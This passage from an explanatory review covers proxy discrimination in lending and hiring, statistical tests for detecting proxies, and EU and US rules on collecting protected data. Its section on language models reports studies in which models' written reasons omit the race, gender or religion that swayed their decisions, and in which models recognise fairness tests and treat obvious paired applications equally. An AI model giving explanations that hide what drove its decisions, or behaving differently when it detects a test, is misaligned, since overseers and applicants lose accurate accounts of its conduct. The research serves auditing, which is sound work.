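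Many features that each weakly predict a person's group can together predict it well. For example, if 101 features are each present in 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, guessing someone's group from one of them is right 60 per cent of the time. If the features are independent of each other within each group, guessing A when a person has 51 or more of them, and B otherwise, is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if all 101 repeat the same fact, the guess is still right only 60 per cent of the time. Real data fall between these two cases.

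In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) tested how well they could predict the self-reported race of about 5.2 million American patients from their health records. They first used only names and addresses, then added more than 1,000 other features, including diagnoses, allergies, insurance plans and vital signs. The extra features contributed little, and the predictions still contained substantial error. This is good evidence that a bigger dataset doesn't always expose race, but weaker evidence that such data are harmless. Names and addresses had already revealed a lot, and a proxy that is far from perfect can still improve a model's predictions, as it does for the first bank.

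In other studies that Cheng and colleagues review, however, models could tell Black from White patients in Boston and New York from doctors' notes with considerable accuracy, while more than 40 physicians who read the same notes could not. Another study found that the ordinary financial inputs to credit pricing predicted race better than ZIP codes did in data on Boston mortgages. Intuition is therefore a poor guide to which columns act as proxies. A lender that removes ZIP codes because they are a well-known proxy may leave stronger ones in place.

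### Proxies that somebody chose

A company can also pick a proxy on purpose, which lawyers call masking. After American laws in the mid-twentieth century prohibited banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many of these companies refused to serve areas where mostly African Americans lived, a practice known as redlining, and gave other reasons in public. Prince and Schwarcz count this as intentional proxy discrimination because the companies used location to exclude African Americans.

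Redlining was not efficient. Prince and Schwarcz cite research which found that the boundaries did not accurately reflect the risk in those areas. An investigator can therefore check whether a feature that harms a protected group helps achieve the stated objective. If it doesn't, somebody should explain why it is there. Finding no such feature proves much less, since a prejudiced manager may find a feature that both harms the group and increases profit.

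Modern data make masking easier to carry out and harder to detect. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how the American retailer Target reportedly used purchases of around 25 products to estimate which customers were pregnant and send them advertising. He points out that an organisation could use such a score to discriminate against pregnant women. Its files would contain only shopping records. The formula might be identical to one that a training program produced on its own, so an investigator would have to check emails, meeting notes and earlier versions of the model to learn how the feature got into the system.

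### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had stopped using a system for screening job applicants because it was biased against women. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius's account of the report, Amazon had realised that the system was not rating candidates for software development and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The system had learned from historical data to prefer men, apparently without anyone intending it.

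It combines two problems. The label reflects past decisions, as at St George's medical school, and a CV can reveal an applicant's sex without stating it. A first name usually does, as would a women's college or a women's football team. Even if a developer deleted all of these, the system could still reproduce the old preference through remaining differences in hobbies, career breaks and phrasing.

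Ceccon and colleagues measured how well other data can stand in for a protected characteristic. They trained a model to guess the characteristic from all the other features, and scored it by the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.93 for gender in the Adult income data, 0.98 for ethnicity in data on crime rates, and above 0.99 for gender in chest X-rays. It scored only 0.69 for race in the Compas data and 0.68 for ethnicity in an employment dataset.

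Corrupted labels did the most damage where these scores were high, and did no statistically significant damage in the Compas and employment data, where the scores were low. As the researchers removed features from the Adult data one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with gender, the same corrupted labels did less and less damage. This makes sense, since a model can treat women's records differently only to the extent that it can identify them.

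### Measuring what the features and decisions give away

Ceccon and colleagues' score is a reasonable first test for any system if the investigator knows the protected characteristic for at least a sample of people. On the lending data, postcode alone scores 0.80. But the second bank would get the same score, because the score depends only on who lives where. It measures whether the data could serve as a proxy (proxy capacity), not whether the model gains from using them that way (proxy use).

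A different approach is to ignore the features and examine the decisions. Swisher proposes that the law should presume proxy discrimination when a system's output carries more than a set amount of information about a protected characteristic. He measures this with mutual information, a quantity from information theory:

*I* = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

Here *x* is the group, *y* is the decision, and Σ sums over every combination of the two. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if group and decision were unrelated. For two groups of equal size, the result ranges from 0 bits, when the decision gives no information about the group, to 1 bit, when the group can be determined from the decision with certainty.

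Of the bank's 1,000 applicants, 40 per cent are approved members of A, 10 per cent refused members of A, 10 per cent approved members of B and 40 per cent refused members of B. If group and decision were unrelated, each figure would be 25 per cent. The sum is therefore 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.28 bits. Postcode also gives 0.28 bits, because the bank's decision simply follows the district. Swisher uses the same numbers for an imaginary hiring system and suggests 0.1 bits as a possible ceiling, which the bank exceeds.

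Usefully, this test does not require anyone to identify the proxy among hundreds of features. But the second bank also scores 0.28 bits, so the test does not isolate proxy discrimination as Prince and Schwarcz define it. The ceiling is also fairly high, since a bank that approved 68 per cent of one group and 32 per cent of an equally large one would narrowly pass.

The test can also miss discrimination against small groups. If a group makes up 1 per cent of applicants, a system that refused all of its members and accepted everyone else would score only about 0.08 bits and pass. Swisher proposes dividing the score by its maximum possible value for that characteristic, which would fix this and should probably be part of any such rule. He also says that the test ordinarily needs only the data used to train and validate the system, but a bank that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity would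 need more.

### Proxies that averages miss

Averaging over a whole population can hide a feature that reveals very little about most people but almost everything about a few. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), by an employee of the American lender Upstart, offers a test for such cases. The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as tenths of the income range, finds the region where the protected group makes up the largest share, and compares that share with a threshold.

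A fixed threshold would treat groups unequally. Suppose the rule were that a feature is a proxy if some region consists of at least 95 per cent group members. For a group that makes up half the population, the region would have to multiply the odds of membership by 19. For a group of 3 per cent it would have to multiply them by about 614, so hardly any feature would ever count as a proxy for a small minority. Sharma instead fixes the multiplier, *B*, and calculates the threshold from the group's overall share, π:

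*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π)

Sharma tried the test on artificial data in which the protected group made up 20 per cent of records. The table compares three features whose underlying association with the group is equally strong. At *B* = 19 the threshold is 0.83.

| How the feature reveals the group | Highest group share in any region | Correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily, across all its values | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.263 |
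| Only within one pocket of values | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.126 |
| Through a value that 1% of records have | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.012 |

All three features exceed the threshold. Someone who looked only at correlations would have cleared the second feature and probably the third.

On the real Adult data, the test identified the entry "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. Mutual information gave a misleading ranking on the same data, scoring birth in the United States above birth in China, India or Vietnam as a clue to whether someone was of Asian or Pacific Islander origin. This happened because the measure counts evidence against membership as well as evidence for it, and people born in the United States are a very large category.

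The test still depends on the value chosen for *B*. In the lending example, group B makes up half of all applicants and 80 per cent of those in the south, so living there multiplies the odds of belonging to B by 4. The postcode counts as a proxy at *B* = 3, which Sharma uses in one experiment and which sets the threshold at 75 per cent, but not at *B* = 19, where the threshold is 95 per cent. A company could therefore clear the feature that produces its ethnic gap by setting a higher *B*. Sharma suggests taking reference points from features that lenders have already reviewed and accepted, such as credit scores, but this assumes that the earlier reviews were right.

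### Combinations of features

Sharma's test examines one feature at a time, so it can miss features that reveal a group only in combination. Sonna and Grastien (2025) use logic to study such combinations in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*. In a well-known set of German credit data, they found no woman who was single and wanted the loan for a car. Any single applicant in those data who wanted a car loan was therefore a man, although neither fact alone reveals an applicant's sex.

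The method starts from an individual decision. It removes facts about the applicant one by one, keeping only those without which the decision could have been different. The remaining facts are a minimal set that guarantees the result. If all the real people who share those facts have the same protected characteristic, the set is a factor of proxy discrimination. In one example, a model rates an invented applicant, Yahya, as a good risk. Five facts guarantee his rating, including that he is single and buying a car, and only men in the data share all five.

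Sonna and Grastien also prove that, wherever such a proxy exists, two systems can make the same decision about every real person even though only one of them uses the protected characteristic. For example, one rule might approve car buyers who are single, and another only those who are single and male. On the German data, the two rules would make the same decisions, but a check for whether the formula mentions sex would distinguish them.

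The weakness of this approach is that it only finds proxies that establish group membership with certainty. A single woman with a car loan would disprove the implication, and there are plenty of them outside the dataset. The method would also find nothing wrong with the first bank, because 100 members of B live in the north and 100 members of A live in the south. Most proxies are probably like this, making membership of a group more likely without guaranteeing it.

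### Testing whether the model gains from the proxy

To tell the two banks apart, an investigator needs the outcomes as well as the features. In a test that follows from Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the investigator fits a statistical model that predicts repayment from postcode, then fits it again with ethnic group included, and checks whether the effect of postcode changes. At the first bank, living in the north raises the predicted repayment rate by 6 percentage points when the model leaves out ethnic group. When the model includes it, the effect of postcode falls to zero and ethnic group accounts for a difference of 10 points. At the second bank, the effect of postcode is 6 points in both models.

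Real results are rarely so clear-cut, and investigators have to decide whether a change in the effect is larger than chance would produce. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, argue that for automated prices the usual calculation makes the change look much more uncertain than it is, because it treats the two fitted models as if they came from separate samples. Both models describe the same set of prices, and a pricing formula always returns the same price for the same customer.

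The researchers tested premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. With the usual formula, none showed proxy discrimination. With the corrected formula, the change was statistically significant for all 34, and for 16 it also exceeded the researchers' threshold. An insurer that passed such an audit in the past may have passed only because the formula was flawed. The data describe ZIP codes instead of individual customers, and the researchers had to estimate the protected characteristic, so they present the results as an illustration, not a verdict on any company.

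The result also depends on what the statistical model tries to explain. Huang and Hooker apply the test to prices, which customers face and outsiders can collect. Applied to the first bank's decisions, the test would show no change, because postcode alone settles every decision and adding ethnic group explains nothing further. An investigator can detect the proxy only by using repayment records, which the bank has but a rejected applicant does not.

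Missing data on ethnicity complicate all of these tests. American researchers and lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses. Huang and Hooker warn that using an estimated characteristic can distort the measured gap, and that correcting for the uncertainty does not remove this error. Another problem arises if address is also the suspected feature, because the test then compares address with an estimate of race that is partly based on address.

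### What removal throws away

A bank that finds all these proxies might delete every feature that correlates with ethnicity. This would not harm the first bank's applicants. Without postcodes, the bank would predict 85 per cent for everyone, which is its break-even point, and it would lose only the profit it made by sorting people by group.

Most features that correlate with a protected characteristic also distinguish between members of the same group. Suppose that people who have paid their rent late default more often in both ethnic groups, and that late payment is more common in group B. Rent records then correlate with ethnicity, but if the bank deletes them, careful payers in group B lose the evidence that would have set them apart, and the bank has to judge them by whatever data it has left. A better lending rule would also need this kind of information.

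Barocas and Selbst, quoted by Zuiderveen Borgesius, acknowledge that withholding such variables often removes criteria of "demonstrable and justifiable relevance" to the decision. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, adds that there is no obvious way to determine how strong a correlation has to be before it is worrying, or how relevant a feature has to be to justify keeping it. The test within groups helps by showing how much of a feature's value remains once ethnicity is taken into account, but it does not establish how much is enough to justify keeping the feature.

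A developer can sometimes alter a feature so that it still helps prediction but reveals less about a protected characteristic. Sharma gives the example of a long credit history, which helps predict repayment but also reveals that someone is old. If the lender caps the figure, it can still tell new borrowers from established ones without singling out the oldest. Sharma also trained models to make such adjustments automatically. In Californian census data, a low level of schooling was a proxy for one racial category, and deleting schooling reduced an income model's accuracy score from 0.896 to 0.887. Adjusted versions of the schooling data kept between 51 and 89 per cent of what schooling had contributed, and the versions that concealed race best kept the least. The legal scholar Cofone similarly recommends that companies modify their training data, since blocking attributes is ineffective.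 But adjusting one column does not stop the remaining columns from jointly revealing the group.

For insurance, Zhang and colleagues build on a method that starts from the identity for blind predictions. It estimates each group's outcome rate separately, then averages the rates using the same fixed weights for everyone instead of weights that depend on a person's features. With weights of one half, the first bank's prediction becomes 85 per cent in both districts, so the postcode no longer affects it. The second bank's predictions remain at 88 and 82 per cent because there the district helps predict the outcome independently of the group.

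Calculating those separate rates requires knowing which group past customers belonged to. A bank that has never collected such data, perhaps to be fair, can't apply the method or run most of the tests above. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could allow or even require companies to collect the data. Zhang and colleagues propose that a trusted third party hold the data, with random errors added to protect each customer's privacy. They show that the third party can still estimate the fair price from the altered records.

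## Testing whether a language model recognises what drives its decisions

A language model can define discrimination and reject it when asked. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3 70B whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and negative traits. It agreed with about 8 per cent. But when the researchers asked it to match such words with "black" or "white", it matched the negative ones with "black" 91 per cent of the time.

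A model's explanation of a decision can also omit what drove it. In one experiment from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one, describing the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, reasoning that good credit outweighed the same debts. It never gave religion as a reason, so a loan officer reading either explanation would have had no cause to suspect bias. An investigator can find the effect only by changing the application and comparing the decisions.

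### Counting the flips

Economists developed the paired test to study human employers. They send out applications that are identical except for a name and compare the replies. Keita and colleagues cite an American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

An investigator can test whether an attribute affects a language model's decisions by writing two versions of an application that differ only in that attribute, submitting them in separate requests so that the model cannot compare them, and repeating this with many applications. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this method in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* to test GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. They used 24,024 pairs of job applications, each with one name typical of Black Americans and one typical of White Americans. The model made the same decision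 for both candidates in 22,628 pairs, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953, and accepted only the Black-named candidate in 443. The acceptance rate was therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, higher for White-named candidates.

Pairs with matching decisions say nothing about which group the model favours. If names made no difference, the remaining pairs, the flips, should divide about evenly between the two directions, like tosses of a coin. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how far they depart from an even split:

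χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here *b* and *c* are the numbers of flips in each direction. For GPT-3.5-turbo the result is 509²/1,396, or about 186. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty.

The last step is to read what the model wrote about the flipped pairs. If the flips clearly favour one direction and the model seldom cites the attribute as a reason, the effect is an unverbalised bias. Gao and colleagues could not take this step because they let the model answer only "yes" or "no".

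### Seven models and three kinds of decision

*Biases in the Blind Spot* automates the search, so nobody has to guess beforehand which attributes matter. For each task, one language model read 30 sample applications and suggested attributes that might sway a decision. A second wrote the paired versions. A third discarded the 42 per cent of attributes whose paired versions also differed in other ways. The rest went through McNemar's test on progressively larger samples, with a stricter threshold for significance because testing dozens of attributes produces some false positives by chance.

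An attribute counted as unverbalised if the model cited it in at most 30 per cent of the flipped pairs. Dismissing the attribute as irrelevant counted as citing it, but merely repeating it from the application did not.

The researchers tested three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B), OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The table shows how many of the seven had each kind of unverbalised bias.

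| Decision | Applications | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview for an IT job | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Spanish skills (1) |
| Loan approval | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | English proficiency (3), formal tone (2), religion (1) |
| University admission | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | None |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points and averaged 3.4. In the religion example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often over 2,500 applications, and cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the flips. Its largest effect was for ethnicity. Over 1,490 applications, it approved the minority versions 6 points more often, but cited ethnicity in only 1.7 per cent of the flips. In one pair, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of 156,564 dollars. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model refused the loan, describing the income as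 "exceptionally high for a janitor" and a possible sign of fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model approved the loan and described the same income as a "strong income level".

Every gender effect in the study favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. The researchers use "bias" only to mean a systematic shift in decisions, and leave others to judge whether a shift is unfair. A man who loses an interview because of his sex might reasonably call that discrimination. Some of the other effects could hurt minorities. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.8 points more often for applications in flawless English than for those with frequent errors, and such errors are a plausible proxy for having grown up in another country.

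The researchers checked their method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to follow known preferences. In 40 cases they told the model to keep the preference secret, and the method detected 34 of them. In another 40 they told it to state the preference openly, and the method correctly excluded all 40. A faulty method is therefore unlikely to explain the main results. It is less certain that each pair isolates a single attribute, since a first name can suggest age or social class as well as sex.

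### Realistic hiring prompts

Simple test prompts can make a model look fairer than it would be in real use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple prompts that included a warning against bias, and found almost no difference between groups. They then kept the warning but added realistic details such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B, which had shown a gap of 2 points in interview rates, now favoured Black candidates by 11 points. Across all models and settings, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

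Karvonen and Marks removed one likely cause, the language about diversity on the careers page of Meta, one of the companies used, and gaps of similar size remained. When they took names out of the résumés and added membership of a university's alumni network, models still favoured candidates from historically Black institutions such as Howard over those from Georgetown or Emory.

The researchers also searched the written reasoning of three commercial models in settings with a significant gap, first by keyword and then with GPT-4o as a reader. They found no mention of race or gender in any justification. They again found none when they examined the 63 résumés on which changing the race or gender had flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. That model had been trained in step-by-step reasoning, which some researchers expected to make explanations more faithful.

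### Biased reasoning and biased answers

Openly prejudiced reasoning does not reliably predict a biased answer. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested five models on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which of them committed a crime, but gives no evidence, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases (1 would be a perfect match). Another language model judged which reasoning was biased, and its mistakes would also have weakened the correlation.

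Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *BiasTrace*, looked for subtler signs on the same questions. They labelled habits such as making assumptions about a group, bringing in outside facts, and repeatedly switching between answers, which they call overthinking. In two Qwen3 models, overthinking predicted stereotyped answers best, so a search for offensive phrases would miss many of the traces that end in such answers. These are associations, however, and a question that is hard for the model might cause both the switching and the stereotyped answer.

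Telling a model to think step by step does not reliably help either. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' answers to questions about gender with and without that instruction. On the BBQ benchmark, Mistral-7B correctly declined to choose 64 per cent of the time without the instruction and 95 per cent with it. On questions about gender and economic status, the instruction lowered QwQ's rate from 85 to 68 per cent.

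Pearman and colleagues also classified more than 27,000 pieces of reasoning. Logically coherent reasoning was about as common before biased answers as before correct ones, and some answers contradicted the reasoning that preceded them. In most of the cases they examined, a small second model could predict from the first model's internal numbers whether its answer would follow the stereotype, whether or not the first model wrote out its reasoning. They conclude that step-by-step reasoning changes the model's visible output more than the underlying process. As with the X-ray models, however, a network can contain this information without using it.

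Refusals can conceal preferences too. Developers train models to decline offensive questions, and many benchmarks count a refusal as a fair response. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) changed numbers inside several models to make the models refuse less often. The models' answers then revealed unfair preferences.

### Why the reasoning leaves the attribute out

There are at least three possible explanations for an unverbalised bias, and each calls for a different test.

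The model may encode the attribute and use it without reporting it. If so, changing the internal representation of race should shrink the gap even though the application stays the same. Karvonen and Marks tried this on four open models. They found a direction for race by subtracting group averages, as Fuentes and Mueller did for competence, but with texts about White and Black people. They then moved every applicant to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

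*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *m*)*u*

Here *v* is the set of internal numbers at one point in the text, *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, *v*·*u* is the applicant's position along that direction, and *m* is the midpoint. If the White average is 3 and the Black average is −1, the midpoint is 1, and an applicant at 2.5 moves down by 1.5. Afterwards every applicant is at 1, and the other information in *v* remains. The researchers did the same for gender, in every layer.

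The gaps fell below 1 point in most settings and below 2.5 points in all. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The direction came from a separate set of artificial texts in which names signalled race, yet the edit also reduced the effect of university affiliations, which is good evidence that the models had been inferring race from them. But the models that failed to mention race were commercial ones, whose internal numbers the researchers could not edit, so the case that models encode race without reporting it combines findings from different systems.

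Sun and colleagues found a case in which encoding race more strongly reduced bias. In their word-matching task, the safety-trained version of Llama 3 represented "black" mainly as a colour. When they inserted internal numbers produced by a text about race, biased matches in a smaller Llama 3 model fell from 97 to 71 per cent. They suspect that safety training takes effect only when the model represents race as relevant. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the model did represent race and was much less biased. Applications usually contain names, so the hiring experiments are probably a better guide to lending and recruitment than the word-matching task.

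A second explanation is that the model already leans towards an answer, perhaps before it writes a word, and composes its reasoning to fit. The janitor's application seems consistent with this, because the model treats the same income as evidence of fraud in one version and of strength in the other. An investigator could test the explanation by pasting the reasoning written for the Caucasian applicant into the African American applicant's file and asking only for the decision. The reasoning has real influence if the decision follows the pasted text, and little if it follows the applicant's ethnicity. The investigator could also try to predict the decision from the model's internal numbers before it has written anything.

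The evidence is mixed. When Rajwal and colleagues gave five models unbiased reasoning to work from, bias in the answers fell in all of them, so the text has at least some influence. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same factual question under different conditions. The reasoning steps stayed highly similar and only the final attribution changed, except in GPT-4o, whose reasoning changed along with its answer. Reasoning written to fit an answer should change when the answer does, as it did for the janitor. The questions did not concern demographic groups, so the pattern may not hold for loans.

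The third explanation is that the effect is too small to notice in any one case. For religion, for example, a gap of 3.7 points over 2,500 pairs is a surplus of about 92 flips in favour of minority religions. The published significance level implies roughly 350 flips in total, about 221 favouring minority religions and 129 going the other way. Many of these flips were probably accidents, because the researchers used a setting that makes answers vary from one request to the next and asked for only one answer per version. If accidents fall equally on both sides, religion needs to explain only the surplus, or 26 per cent of the flips. A model that mentioned religion every time religion changed its decision could therefore still have stayed under the 30 per cent threshold.

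Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the flips, which is less than 26 per cent but not dramatically less. The same calculation for ethnicity gives about 147 flips, split 118 to 29, so the surplus is 61 per cent of the flips. The model cited ethnicity in only 1.7 per cent. A small surplus can therefore explain much of why the model rarely cited religion, but very little of why it rarely cited ethnicity.

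An investigator could measure the attribute's effect on an individual applicant by submitting each version of the application 50 times. If the model approves one version 45 times and the other 10 times, the effect is large, so its size can't explain why the reasoning leaves the attribute out. If the counts are 27 and 25, there is hardly anything to report in a single decision, and the pattern could be discovered only across many decisions. The bank sees enough decisions to do this, but the model reads one file at a time.

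### What models do cite, and what reduces the effects

Models acknowledge many of the factors that influence them. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, distance from the workplace and international experience significantly affected hiring decisions, but the models openly discussed these factors. In a comparison on loan approval, the filter for attributes that a model cites removed 97 per cent of those proposed for QwQ-32B. The figure was almost identical for a related model without reasoning training, so this training did not make QwQ more likely to cite attributes.

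Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open of the seven models, mentioning one attribute related to race in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In one case it wrote that an applicant named Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority. It sometimes counted minority status in a candidate's favour in admissions, but described such facts as irrelevant in lending. It still favoured women by 2.1 points in loan approvals, without citing gender.

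A model can also cite an attribute without recognising that its decision puts a group at a disadvantage. The paired tests described here check only whether the model cites the attribute, which is easier to measure. A more direct test would give the model figures on how its past decisions affected each group, vary those figures, and see whether both its reasoning and its next decisions change.

Asking for reasoning sometimes reduces the effects themselves. In Karvonen and Marks's study, three leading commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's company description and they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the prompt added that only the top 10 per cent of candidates should get an interview. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave models sets of three moral dilemmas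 that differed only in the people's demographic details. With reasoning switched on, the share of sets with inconsistent verdicts fell from 0.3 to 0.1 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 0.2 to 0.1 for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5, but stayed at 0.1 for Claude and Gemini. The figures are all multiples of 0.1, which suggests that there were few sets and that some improvements may be a single changed verdict. The measure also does not show which group received the harsher verdicts.

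Instructions can reduce some errors but increase others. Ramineni and colleagues told models to rely only on the given facts and to watch for bias. On questions where the text did not give enough evidence for an answer, this cut the error rate of Qwen3-14B from 1.30 to 0.16 per cent. On questions where the text did contain the answer, errors rose from 11 to 29 per cent, mostly because the model answered that it could not tell. If a bank gave its model a similar warning, the model might also ignore evidence in an applicant's favour.

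### Newer models

The direction of these effects appears to have changed between generations of models. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, and only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-named candidates. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black-named candidates, by 0.4 to 3 points, and the other four had no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender. The researchers think the change comes from how developers train models after the initial training on text prediction, but they did not test this.

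Whether a model favours men or women also depends on what it has to decide. In the study by Keita and colleagues, five older or smaller models gave men higher salary estimates, while most later models in the yes-or-no tests preferred women for interviews. To separate the effect of descriptive words from that of names, titles and pronouns, Keita and colleagues used the same descriptive words in the male and female versions of 300 résumés. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models when acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the four when acting as a senior expert.

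In September, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reported in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that they had tested five recent models: the open Chinese models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. In more than 40,000 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, they varied only the applicants' names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black-named and White-named applicants was 0.2 points. The test could have detected a gap of about half a point, so it would easily have detected an effect as large as those in *Biases in the Blind Spot*.

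This is encouraging, but the prompts were minimal, and several older models also looked fair until Karvonen and Marks added a company description. Most of the main tests ran with reasoning switched off, so they cannot show what reasons the new models would cite. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 performs much like its earlier models on prompts about bias, but this does not show how the model's decisions change when only a name is different.

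Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models can often tell when they are being tested. When four applications identical except for the names appeared side by side, the models ranked them equal every time, and in 89 per cent of cases later described the request as a test of fairness or bias. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so equal ranks do not show that the models take special care over race. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models volunteered that description in only 2 per cent of cases. An employer who tests a model with obvious pairs may therefore learn little about how it treats ordinary applicants. In the hidden comparisons, the advantage of being first on the list was about as large as the largest demographic effect.

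Dialect, like a name, can also signal a person's background. In a 2024 *Nature* study by Hofmann and colleagues, summarised by Keita and colleagues, language models of the time suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. Vohra and Ravikiran add that the models responded more favourably when the text stated a person's race outright, and warn that their own results for names may not hold for dialect.

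## Measuring the gap between groups and looking for a fairer rule

An investigator who knows what drives a bank's decisions still has to measure how much worse one group fares and find out whether the bank could have used a rule that produced a smaller gap. The bank that knows only its applicants' postcodes, for example, lends only in the north of its city. It approves 80 per cent of applicants from ethnic group A and 20 per cent of those from group B, and earns 1,500 euros.

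Now suppose the bank can also learn whether each applicant has a clean rent record, with no late payments. Of the 500 applicants in each group, 400 in A and 200 in B have a clean record. In both groups, 95 per cent of people with a clean record repay their loans, compared with 70 per cent of everyone else. Once the bank knows the record, neither postcode nor ethnicity improves its predictions. A loan to someone with a clean record earns on average 0.95 × 15 − 0.05 × 85, or 10 euros, and a loan to anyone else loses 15 on average. The bank earns the most, 6,000 euros, by lending to all 600 people with clean records and no one else. It then approves 80 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B.

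The bank now earns four times as much and accepts twice as many members of B. Its old rule did not use ethnicity and was efficient for a bank that had only postcodes, but a fairer and more profitable rule was available. If collecting rent records costs more than 4.50 euros per applicant, however, the cost exceeds the extra 4,500 euros the bank earns, and the postcode rule is again more profitable.

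### Why the gap stays out of sight

Suppose the bank refuses a member of group B who has paid her rent late. It would also refuse a member of group A with the same record. Nothing in her file shows that the bank refused 60 per cent of her group, compared with 20 per cent of group A.

Overall accuracy does not show the gap either. A decision is correct if the bank approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. The rent rule is correct for 69 per cent of applicants, which is the average of 82 per cent in group A and 56 per cent in group B. It also refuses 280 people who would have repaid, 210 of them from B. Somebody could calculate the 69 per cent and the 280 without knowing anyone's ethnicity. The gap appears only when they sort the decisions by ethnicity, which requires knowing the ethnicity of at least a sample of applicants.

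### Legal limits on collecting the data

American lenders may not ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex except in certain circumstances, according to the country's consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2017). Home loans are the main exception. Mortgage lenders must ask about ethnicity, race and sex, but applicants may decline to answer, and under CFPB rules the lender then records these details as far as possible from the applicant's appearance or surname. Sharma points out that the estimates of race lenders use for other loans can hide a proxy, because they make a district's ethnic mix look closer to the average for the whole population than it is.

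American employers must file annual reports on the race and sex of their staff. In July 2026 the EEOC, which regulates discrimination at work, proposed ending this requirement (EEOC, 2026). The law firm Seyfarth notes that the requirement stays in place until the agency issues a final rule.

European law puts ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other traits into special categories of personal data, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. The list that accompanies the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a* does not include sex or age. A bank can therefore compare women with men more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

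The AI Act originally let only the developers of high-risk systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, but a bank that bought its system from another company could not rely on this permission. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, extends the permission to deployers, such as this bank, and to systems that are not high-risk.

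Processing must be "strictly necessary", a higher threshold than the European Commission proposed, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). An organisation may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must limit and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These safeguards protect people from misuse of their data, but they may hamper testing. The ban on sharing seems hard to reconcile with having a trusted third party hold customers' data for insurers. Deleting the data after correcting a bias also makes it harder to notice if the bias returns.

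The new article allows deployers to look for bias but explicitly does not require it. A bank that would rather not know whether its system is biased can choose not to collect the data without breaching the article. Developers of high-risk systems must look for bias, a duty that applies to credit and hiring systems from December 2027. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the law does not define at all how developers should do this.

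### Three measures of the gap

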